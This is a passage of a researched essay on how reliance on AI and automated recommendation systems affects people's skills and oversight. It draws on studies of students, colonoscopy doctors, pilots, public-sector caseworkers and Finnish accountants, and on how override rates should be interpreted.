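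Engineers who were recorded typing out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it in. Bainbridge made a similar point earlier about plant operators' logs. A procedure that made a benefits officer re-enter a recommended debt by hand would probably slow her down without teaching her anything.

### Pupils who lost their tutor at the exam

To test whether the kind of help matters, experimenters have to randomise that too. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did so with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. After a mathematics lesson, the pupils practised in one of three ways and then took an exam without AI. One group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4 that would give the answer. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to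 Knowledge at Wharton. The third had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

In practice sessions, pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor did 127% better. In the exam, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than pupils who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues think the group had used GPT Base as a "crutch". Pupils with GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but they did not keep their lead in the exam.

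A school that judged the two tools by practice results would have seen only improvement. A manager who looks only at what staff produce with the system on is in the same position. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University quoted by Lenharo, sees this gap between performance and learning among programmers, who he says are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

The comparison is stronger evidence about the design of AI help than the engineers' patterns of use, because the pupils didn't choose their tutor. But it doesn't isolate the effect of hints, since GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input. The experimenters assigned about 50 whole classrooms rather than individual pupils, so the study provides less independent evidence than a thousand pupils would suggest. The tutoring sessions also covered only about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to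 *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper.

### Trials with no loss, or a gain

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes several other trials that found different average effects. In a 117-person trial by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. A trial of that size could miss a moderate effect on learning in either direction, so this is weak evidence that AI is harmless. Participants with ChatGPT also monitored their own work less.

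Contractor and Reyes gave 211 participants a supervised test and found that access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain was still there a week later. By contrast, in trials with 1,222 people in total, Liu and colleagues found that help improved performance while it lasted, but people then did worse alone, by about 0.42 standard deviations.

These trials differ too much in their tasks to count as replications of the experiment with engineers, but they rule out any simple claim that AI help reduces learning. Their results are consistent about who benefits. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once it was gone. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions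 instead of hints. Participants chose how to use the assistant, which weakens both comparisons, as it does the engineers' table. But the pupils were given a type of help at random and their results showed the same pattern, so the contrast is more likely to be real.

### Missing an obvious error

An unaided test shows whether someone can do the work, but a reviewer must also notice when a recommendation in front of them is wrong. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared three kinds of help from a chatbot: instructions only, answers only, and both together. He reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that people who received direct answers tended to rely on the chatbot more over time. When it later gave incorrect guidance, this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. The 2026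 article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports a claim about the direction of the effect but not its size.

This sequence resembles office work more closely than a one-off test does, because staff usually meet a system's mistakes after a long run of correct recommendations, when they have good reason to trust it. But people are unlikely to lose the ability to see an obvious error during an experiment, so automation bias is the more natural explanation. Spatola recommends that agencies test whether staff can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it.

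Some researchers already run such tests using a method called Joint Activity Testing, in which they observe how people perform alongside an AI that does well, moderately or badly on a given task. They report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* that AI help improves results in some situations and worsens them in others, and that experts often struggle to recognise and recover from the AI's mistakes. An average over all cases would hide this, because a good system makes few mistakes and its benefits in other cases can outweigh them.

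### Officials and advice that fits their expectations

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested automation bias in a public-sector setting. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In this experiment and a second one, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and the researchers concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias.

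Their test is narrower than the usual meaning of the term, because it shows only whether people defer more to a machine than to a person. If participants deferred too readily to both, the test would find no difference, even though they were ignoring contrary evidence. The result is still evidence against the idea that officials are in awe of computers. Spatola likewise found that human expertise still influences people's judgements more than algorithmic expertise does.

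The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In a benefits office, an officer would check the averaging for carers she sympathises with and accept the figure for the others. The office might then catch a good share of errors overall, while nearly all those it missed affected one group.

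A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Civil servants might have behaved differently from the earlier participants even without the scandal, or the earlier effect might not be robust.

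*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuitive judgement, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. They didn't follow the system blindly, so they could in principle have corrected its mistakes, but they could also have rejected correct recommendations when their own judgement was wrong.

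The police result is only partly reassuring for an organisation that is losing expertise. The officers resisted because they had professional judgement of their own, which the recommendation could contradict. A recruit who has only ever worked with the system has less of that judgement, so fewer recommendations will strike her as wrong. Explanations may not make up for this. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that found explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when they are easier to work through than the task itself and people have a reason to make the effort. Neither condition may be met when an officer has a queue of alerts to get through.

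### The limits of short experiments

These experiments lasted minutes, weeks or at most part of a school year. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that the study doesn't resolve whether such a score predicts longer-term skill. A single test also measures only the gap between two groups at one moment, so it can't provide the rate of forgetting needed for the mathematical models.

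This could bias the results in either direction. Shen and Tamkin expect that AI agents, which can complete a whole task with little human involvement, would reduce learning more than their chatbot did. But their participants were paid a flat fee of $150 and did not need Trio afterwards. An engineer who had to use it again the following week might well go back and learn it. Shen and Tamkin also compared AI help only with working alone. In many workplaces, a recruit without AI would ask a colleague, who may simply give them the answer too.

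Most of the participants were learning something new, so the results are better evidence of missed learning than of skill erosion. The best-known evidence on experienced people is a Polish study, which found that after doctors began using AI, they detected fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it. The study compared periods before and after the tool was introduced, without randomisation.

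A larger gap is that no experiment appears to have randomly assigned whole organisations to work with or without a recommendation system and then followed them for years. Experiments on individuals can't show whether an employer stops hiring people with the skill, whether veterans pass on what they know before they leave, or whether an organisation notices that it is losing the skill and retrains its staff.

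Such an experiment would be hard to run. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people meant to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot about 25% did so despite explicit warnings, and the problem stopped only when they changed recruitment platform and could check screen recordings. Keeping an office from using AI for several years would be much harder. A department with many local offices could introduce a system in stages, in random order, and test staff every year on cases without its recommendations. But the comparison would end once the last office had the system, so a three-year rollout would give at most three years of evidence, and many of the staff who had learned the work without the system would still be there.

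## How professionals perform when the tool is taken away

Some workplaces switch a tool on and off for their own reasons, which lets researchers see how experienced people manage without it. Four Polish clinics did this from late 2021, for a trial of software that looks for growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The software marked suspicious spots on the doctor's screen on some days and was off on others, when doctors searched unaided, as they had before it arrived.

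### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before each clinic introduced AI software with those from the three months after. The first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction were left out because the doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

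The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. An adenoma is a benign growth that may become cancer, and removing it prevents that. Doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer or die of it. Henry and East suggest in a 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, that this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel wall.

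Before the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of the original rate. It fell at all four clinics, and only four of the doctors improved. If the two groups of patients were alike, about six in every hundred had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

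The missed growths may have been mostly the less dangerous ones. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063, compared with 0.062), and they found eight cancers, compared with six before. But both are too rare for a study of 1,443 patients to rule out a harmful drop in detection.

### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, so the detection rate could have fallen because the later patients had fewer of them. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 against 62, and patients of 60 or over had more than three times the odds of a detected adenoma. But more of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the introduction of AI.

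Adjustment can account only for recorded differences, and the clinics had no recorded reason for the examination in 37% of cases. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains. Zhou also notes that the study lacks withdrawal times, which are how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out. Those times would have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

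The doctors had some reason to hurry, because the clinics did 795 of these colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre España that this increase in workload could have lowered detection, since busier doctors have less time and get tired. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase among their study's limitations. They attribute it to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients with symptoms or other medical reasons from their waiting lists. The count leaves out the screening examinations that the doctors were no longer doing, so their total workload may have grown much less than the figures suggest. But the suspension gives more reason to worry that the patients differed between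 the two periods, because those from a waiting list may differ from those the clinics would otherwise have seen.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients examined with the software on, also below the original 28.4%, although this smaller difference could be chance. Whatever lowered detection in the second period may therefore have affected examinations with the software too. Different patients or a heavier workload would have that effect, but so would doctors searching less carefully in every examination, with the software making up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation. They add that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, trials that compare detection with and without AI will exaggerate how much the software helps.

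Clinics with high starting rates had the largest falls, with one going from 39.7% to about 27.6%. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That would explain why rates fell further at some clinics than at others, but it doesn't explain well why they fell at all four. A more basic weakness is that the study covers only one period before the change, so nobody can tell whether detection was already declining or varies with the season. A Polish clinic that lost its screening work in the same month but never bought the software would have been a useful comparison.

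Budzyń and colleagues say they kept the study short so that the doctors' skills would not have time to change for other reasons. But three months is also a short time for someone with 27 years of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. A change of habit seems more likely. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the image less when the software was on. Doctors who have learned to wait for a marker may keep waiting when the software is off. This differs from both a loss of skill and automation bias in the strict sense, which requires a recommendation to follow. If this is what happened, the doctors should recover quickly once the software is gone.

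Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the study, interpret the result more favourably. They think doctors shifted their effort from watching for growths to other parts of the work, such as exposing the whole bowel wall, and that this is unsafe only if the hospital lets the unaided skill lapse. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish data contain no sign that anything else improved. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to determine whether the effect is real.

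### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial has since tested how doctors perform after the software is removed altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The Norwegian trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which tracks the adenoma rate and doesn't require a laboratory result.

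| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegians did about as well after the software was removed as before it was introduced, and three of the six improved. This fits the idea of a habit that wears off, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians were not. But the trial doesn't refute the Polish result. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also didn't improve these doctors' results, and some disliked its sound signal, so they may not have come to rely on it. And if the Polish doctors were mainly missing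 small adenomas, the trial's count of polyps of 5 mm or more might not show the same loss.

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on, but the gain did not clearly last. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were about the same as before the software. The unadjusted rate in the table is higher, at 36.3% compared with 31.9%, but the doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few of the examinations in the last phase. These doctors had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies at the start, and about a year and a half passed on average between their first and third phases, so they might have been expected to improve. Because no group trained without AI, the trial can't show whether the software held them back or whether they had already levelled off.

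The Japanese evidence is harder to reconcile with the fall in Poland. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied one hospital for three years, with the software in half of the examination rooms. Doctors moved between aided and unaided work, much as in Poland, so Pedersen and colleagues' explanation for Norway doesn't apply. Yet in unaided work, doctors who had started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

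Doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by the software. Some of the researchers had also helped develop the software, as *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial on the study, acknowledges. The editorial also describes the Polish fall as greatest among less experienced doctors, although the Polish study included none. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team concede that studies of this question differ too much in period, population and method to allow a definite conclusion.

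Based on the three studies, experienced doctors seem unlikely to suffer a lasting loss of skill after a few months of using the software. Their performance could still drop temporarily on days without it, which would matter to a hospital whose system fails. None of the studies followed doctors who had used the software every day for ten years.

### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for decades, so studies of them provide better evidence on long exposure. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator through routine and unusual situations. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their performance and asked them what they were thinking about.

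The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the map display, some lost track of the aircraft's position or were unsure of the next navigational step, and some failed to recognise that an instrument had broken. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots follow what the automation is doing.

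Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to the letters, cite aviation as a field where too much automation has diminished manual skill. They rely on a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, in which airline pilots flew an approach by hand and recent practice mattered more than total experience. This is compatible with Casner and colleagues' result, since a skill can be mostly intact and still be better in people who use it often. But the studies differ in emphasis, and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, has emphasised manual skills. In January 2013, it advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand more often, because continuous use of automatic systems doesn't reinforce those skills. If Casner and colleagues are right, flying by hand does little for pilots' navigation skills when they still rely on the map display.

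This suggests that people lose the ability to keep track of a situation and work out what has gone wrong before they lose practised movements. Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to deteriorate. The evidence for this order is modest. Casner and colleagues tested only sixteen pilots and had no results from before those pilots flew automated aircraft, so some may always have been weaker at navigation than at handling.

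The colonoscopy results are consistent with this pattern. The Polish doctors completed 99.5% of unaided examinations before the software was introduced and 98.8% afterwards, so they could evidently still steer the camera through the bowel. Their detection declined, and that was the part the software had been doing for them. But they had kept steering every day, so the results can't show that manual skills last longer than detection skills when neither is used. A benefits officer with the equivalent loss could still average five weeks of earnings when told to, but would no longer notice which files need it.

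### What people believe about their own skills

Surveys are much easier to run than these studies. Lenharo reports a June 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. This is evidence of how widespread the concern is, and perhaps that staff would welcome practice without the tool. It doesn't show how many have lost skills, because doctors can worry about a system they have barely used, or depend on one without worrying.

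This kind of loss is hard for people to notice while the tool is running, because their results stay good and they can't see how much of the result is their own. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma sees an apparently healthy bowel, and if a cancer develops, it may be years before anyone finds it. Natali and colleagues describe skill loss in medicine as gradual and often imperceptible, and add that the skills most affected, such as tacit knowledge, are hard to quantify. Accountants in a Finnish researcher's study did not discover that they had forgotten how to do routine tasks until their firm took the software away.

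Experts can also misjudge the risk to other people's skills. The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected a small effect at most, and had assumed that experienced clinicians would be less affected. The pilots' reports could have led to the opposite error, overestimating the loss of skill. The pilots said, no doubt truthfully, that they seldom flew by hand, but they had not lost their handling skills.

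In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who use its Claude models for much of their programming, and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared they were losing the coding skills they need to check Claude's work and recognise its mistakes, a problem Anthropic calls a "paradox of supervision". Because the engineers know their work well, their accounts are useful for identifying which skills to test. But the survey didn't test whether they could still find faults in code without Claude, and engineers who had lost some of that ability might not realise it, because they would also overlook some of the mistakes that could have revealed the loss.

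## How often officials override recommendations

Counting how often staff override their software is much easier than testing them without it, because the software can log overrides, while a test takes planning. The count is also tempting as evidence that human oversight works, and governments rely heavily on such oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) identifies 41 policy documents that require or recommend it. Reported override rates for several European systems are very low.

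### Poland, Catalonia and Spain

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software that assigned each unemployed person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A counsellor interviewed the person and entered the answers, and the software combined them with data such as age and length of unemployment. About one in three people got the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes. Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 ministry document cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

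Poland's government scrapped the tool in 2019, a year after the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have decided what data the tool used. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, reports in *Poland* that the state audit office also found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

Catalan prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Staff rate the inmate on 10 or 43 items, and the software turns the ratings into a risk level that informs decisions on leave and parole. Pascual's *RisCanvi* (2021) reports that Jordi Camps, a senior official in the prison service, told the newspaper El País that staff changed the level in 1% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes him as saying that staff agreed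 with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more". The two statements are compatible, but the second allows for a rate of up to 5%, and Camps gave no counts. RisCanvi was still in use when the data firm Dribia Data Research audited it in 2022 and 2023. The firm's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) recommended a new predictive model or, failing that, a review of the scores at which an inmate counts as medium or high risk.

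Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the danger to victims of gender violence and to choose protective measures. They reportedly keep its score in about 95% of cases, but that figure is unconfirmed and is weak evidence. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes work to add some AI to VioGén to improve its predictions. These rates are all historical, and staff may use RisCanvi and VioGén differently today.

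The rates also measure different things. Polish counsellors who changed a person's profile changed what that person was entitled to, whereas the risk level that Catalan officials can change is one piece of information in a report. An inmate rated high risk may still get leave, perhaps for a shorter period or with an electronic tag, so the prison service can decide against RisCanvi's result without anyone changing the risk level.

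### Two offices with the same rate

In an invented example, two offices each receive 10,000 recommendations a year, of which 400 are wrong. Staff in each office override 300 of the 10,000, or 3%.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that staff override | 280 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations that staff override | 20 | 260 |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 70% | 10% |
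| Wrong decisions after staff review | 140 | 620 |

Office B would make fewer mistakes if its staff accepted every recommendation, since only the original 400 errors would remain. Its managers could not learn this from the override rate, which is the same as Office A's.

The share of errors that staff catch can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If 10% of Polish profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected at most 5.8% of the errors, even if every change they made was right, but if only 0.5% were wrong, they could have corrected them all. An agency therefore can't interpret its override rate without knowing the error rate, which the log of overrides doesn't contain.

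### Why Polish counsellors changed so few profiles

Officials should rarely override a good system. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, go further and argue that staff should be barred from altering the output of a system that performs substantially better than they do. The Polish tool was a poor candidate for such trust. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that it used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and relied on a formula fitted to prior assumptions rather than results. They don't give the share of wrong profiles in their summary of these faults, but it is hard to believe that fewer than 1% were wrong.

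Skill erosion is also an unlikely explanation, because the 0.58% figure dates from about a year after the tool arrived, too soon for counsellors to have forgotten much. However, they may have had little relevant skill to begin with, because sorting people by "employment potential", as the tool did, was a new task.

Lack of time is a much better explanation. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and in December of that year the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska calculate that this left about 20 seconds per question.

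Changing a profile also took more effort than accepting it. The counsellor had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Nearly half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how and were sometimes willing. But with 234 people per counsellor, a rate of 0.58% is only one or two changes each.

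In Poland, counsellors had to give reasons only when they changed a profile, which may have done harm because they could accept a bad one without explanation. Zerilli and colleagues report that holding officials accountable for their decisions seems to counteract some of the effects of automation bias. To get this benefit, an agency could also require reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

None of this rules out automation bias, which was hard to identify even in the controlled experiments with officials described earlier. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the Polish caseworkers, groups the influences on their oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Only professionalism has much to do with expertise, so an agency that responded to an override rate of 0.58% by sending all its staff on a course might change very little.

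### Judgement that the log misses

Counsellors also used judgement before the software calculated a score. They had to fit each answer into a fixed list, and the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor described choosing "too much competition" for a homeless client if the problem was having no address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if it was personal hygiene. These choices could affect the score. If the counsellor then accepted the profile, the log recorded agreement with the software, even though the profile partly reflected the counsellor's own interpretation.

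The same can happen with RisCanvi, because the prison staff who use it also supply many of its ratings. A psychologist who thinks an inmate is dangerous can rate an ambiguous item as higher risk and then have no reason to override the result. So even when the override rate is low, staff may be influencing the results a lot, for better or worse, without recording why.

People who review one file at a time cannot detect some faults. Dribia Data Research's auditors found that one RisCanvi scale, the short version for predicting breaches of sentence, had rated none of the inmates who later committed a breach as high risk. This alone doesn't show that the scale was faulty, because breaches followed fewer than 1% of assessments, the system's thresholds were set to keep false alarms low, and a low estimate isn't wrong merely because an unlikely event happened. But the auditors also found that the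 software used a threshold of 0.97 for this scale instead of the 3.20 given in the documentation. A psychologist could not have found this discrepancy in an inmate's file, and the prison service had limited means of checking the code, because it was undocumented and depended on one consultant at an outside supplier.

### Allegheny County's faulty scores

The best evidence that officials can resist a faulty system comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to send someone to investigate a family. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, though a worker could still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

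The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had calculated scores from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this error to compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, since workers had no choice about those.

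Workers overrode the tool by not investigating 34% of the cases it labelled mandatory. When the label was a mistake, they overrode it 43% of the time. They did better when the tool understated the risk. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

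The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Whether a score was overstated made little difference to how often they investigated, except in the top band, and even there they followed more than half of the mistaken labels. This may be less of a failure than it seems, because De-Arteaga and colleagues measured mistakes against what the tool would have calculated without the fault, not against the true danger to the child. Most of the errors were small, so a family wrongly labelled mandatory might have been just below the threshold and well worth a visit.

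It is also unclear whether the workers noticed that particular scores were wrong. They may simply have relied on the call and the records, as they had before. They didn't ignore the tool, because they investigated 71% of the cases that a correct score would have labelled mandatory, compared with 58% of such cases before they had the tool. But they seem not to have discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have discovered it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but that they might equally have trusted the displayed data and stopped checking the originals.

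### What the call workers had

The call workers could consult the same administrative records that the tool had misread. If the tool treated a family with a long history as having none, the worker could open the file and see it. The workers had also heard the call, which the tool had not used, and they had time to look things up. This probably explains much of their success, and it limits what other agencies can conclude from it, because the file would not have revealed the error if the tool had read the records correctly but used a wrong formula.

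The county also did not expect workers to follow the score every time, because it measured only one of the things that mattered. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label, yet they overrode it in a third of cases. An extra procedural step therefore doesn't have to make overrides as rare as they were in Poland, at least where staff have time and supervisors are willing to agree.

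Finally, the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but their data can't show this because they end in December 2017, only 17 months after the tool arrived. The researchers also couldn't vary the workers' experience, information or freedom to see which mattered most. If experience was essential, the good results of 2017 depended on a skill that the county would gradually lose as its workers left, much as Bainbridge feared for automated plants. The county would then discover that newer workers lacked this skill only when another fault occurred and they followed the scores.

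### Records that would separate the explanations

An agency that wants to know why its override rate is low first has to measure the quality of its decisions. It can have an experienced official re-decide a sample of files without seeing the recommendation or the original decision. In the invented example, checking all 300 overrides in each office would show that Office A was right in 280 and Office B in 40. A random sample of 500 files per office in which officials accepted the recommendation would contain about 6 errors in Office A and 19 in Office B. Checking 800 files a year per office would therefore be enough to tell the two apart, provided the checking official can still do the work unaided.

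The agency should also keep each recommendation exactly as staff saw it, with the data behind it and any later corrections. De-Arteaga and colleagues could identify the wrong scores only because they had both the displayed score and a recalculated one. A log of changes to the inputs would show some of the adjustments staff make before the software produces a result.

Outcomes are harder to use, partly because an agency learns little about the families it doesn't investigate, a problem known as verification bias. Decisions also change outcomes, since an inmate who is refused leave can't break its conditions. And when a system predicts behaviour, no single case proves it wrong, so the agency has to compare groups. For instance, it can take inmates with the same original score and check whether they reoffended more often when staff had raised their risk level than when staff had left it unchanged.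 In Catalonia, this was hard to do for crimes committed after release. Dribia Data Research had more than 170,000 RisCanvi risk assessments, but for reoffending outside prison it had to use a study of people released in 2015, and it recommended that the prison service record outcomes systematically.

With these records, and some cases that staff decide unaided, an agency could look for different patterns.

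| Possible reason for a low rate | What the agency would find |
|---|---|
| Accurate system | Few errors among accepted recommendations |
| Automation bias | Staff decide cases well unaided but accept wrong recommendations in similar cases |
| Lack of time | Staff catch more errors when they have fewer cases |
| Duty to justify departures | Overrides rise when acceptances need reasons too |
| Skill erosion | The same people decide unaided cases less well than they used to |
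| Missed learning | Recent recruits decide unaided cases less well than earlier recruits did after the same time in the job |

Several of these can be true at once. If the system improves, the override rate should fall even in an office where everyone stays alert, so the agency also has to track the system's error rate. For the last two rows, it also has to record when each person started and whether they ever did the work without the system. Comparing veterans with recruits in a single year isn't enough, because veterans have had more practice of every kind and the weaker ones may have left.

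An agency can cheaply create a baseline by having its staff decide a set of files shortly before it introduces the system and keeping their decisions. It can no longer do this once the people who learned the job without the system have retired.

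## An accounting firm that lost a skill and rebuilt it

An organisation that didn't test its staff before introducing a system may still learn what they can do without it if it later gives the system up. In 2015, a Finnish accounting firm decided to give up such a system and discovered that its accountants could no longer do a task they were legally responsible for. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the firm lost the skill and recovered much of it. The firm has nearly 1,000 employees, and the unit in the study keeps accounts for other companies.

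The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and September 2020. Thirteen of the 16 worked at the firm, two at the software supplier, and one at the national association of accounting firms. The study began as a general inquiry into how automation affects accountants, and narrowed when three experienced accountants said they were struggling without the software.

### A task that accountants learn by doing

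Fixed assets are things a company uses for years, such as machinery, buildings and vehicles. Each year an accountant writes off part of their cost, which is called depreciation. In Finland, a company can write off different amounts in its accounts and its tax return, and an accountant has to keep track of the difference. For example, if a machine costs €100,000, the company might write off €10,000 a year in its accounts and 25% of the remaining value each year in its tax return (invented figures). After two years, the machine is worth €80,000 in the accounts and €56,250 for tax purposes, a gap of €23,750. Mistakes carry over from year to year and become hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance on the forms, so accountants learn mostly from experience.

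In 2008 the firm introduced software built for this task. An accountant entered each asset's price and depreciation method, the software calculated the depreciation and produced a report laid out like the tax form, and the accountant submitted it. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. Rinta-Kahila (2024), in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, says it worked "almost flawlessly", and the accountants recalled no notable errors. The case can therefore show whether they kept the domain expertise needed to catch a wrong report, but not whether they would have caught one.

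### How the accountants lost the skill

At first the software relieved the accountants of the tedious work of managing fixed assets, which left them more time for other things. The results were good, so they came to trust it. Neither the auditors nor the tax office complained about the reports, according to the first account of the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018). The accountants had routinely answered questions from tax officials, but now there were few questions, and the software supplied the answers to many of them. The accountants probably lost a source of learning, since an official's question can reveal that an accountant has misunderstood something.

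They then stopped paying attention to the task in three ways.

- They no longer followed the steps between the data they entered and the report that came out. When the head of the unit later asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the answer was that they came from the software's report.
- They stopped keeping up with tax rules, because the vendor updated the software whenever the law changed.
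- They stopped checking the reports before submitting them. Mary (all the names are pseudonyms) pasted the software's prepared answers into her replies to the tax office without thinking much about them.

Mistakes in this work can lead to higher taxes for the company or, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant. But a check that never finds anything soon seems like a waste of time. Sue, who had worked at the firm for 15 years, said there had been no danger in relying on the software because it worked.

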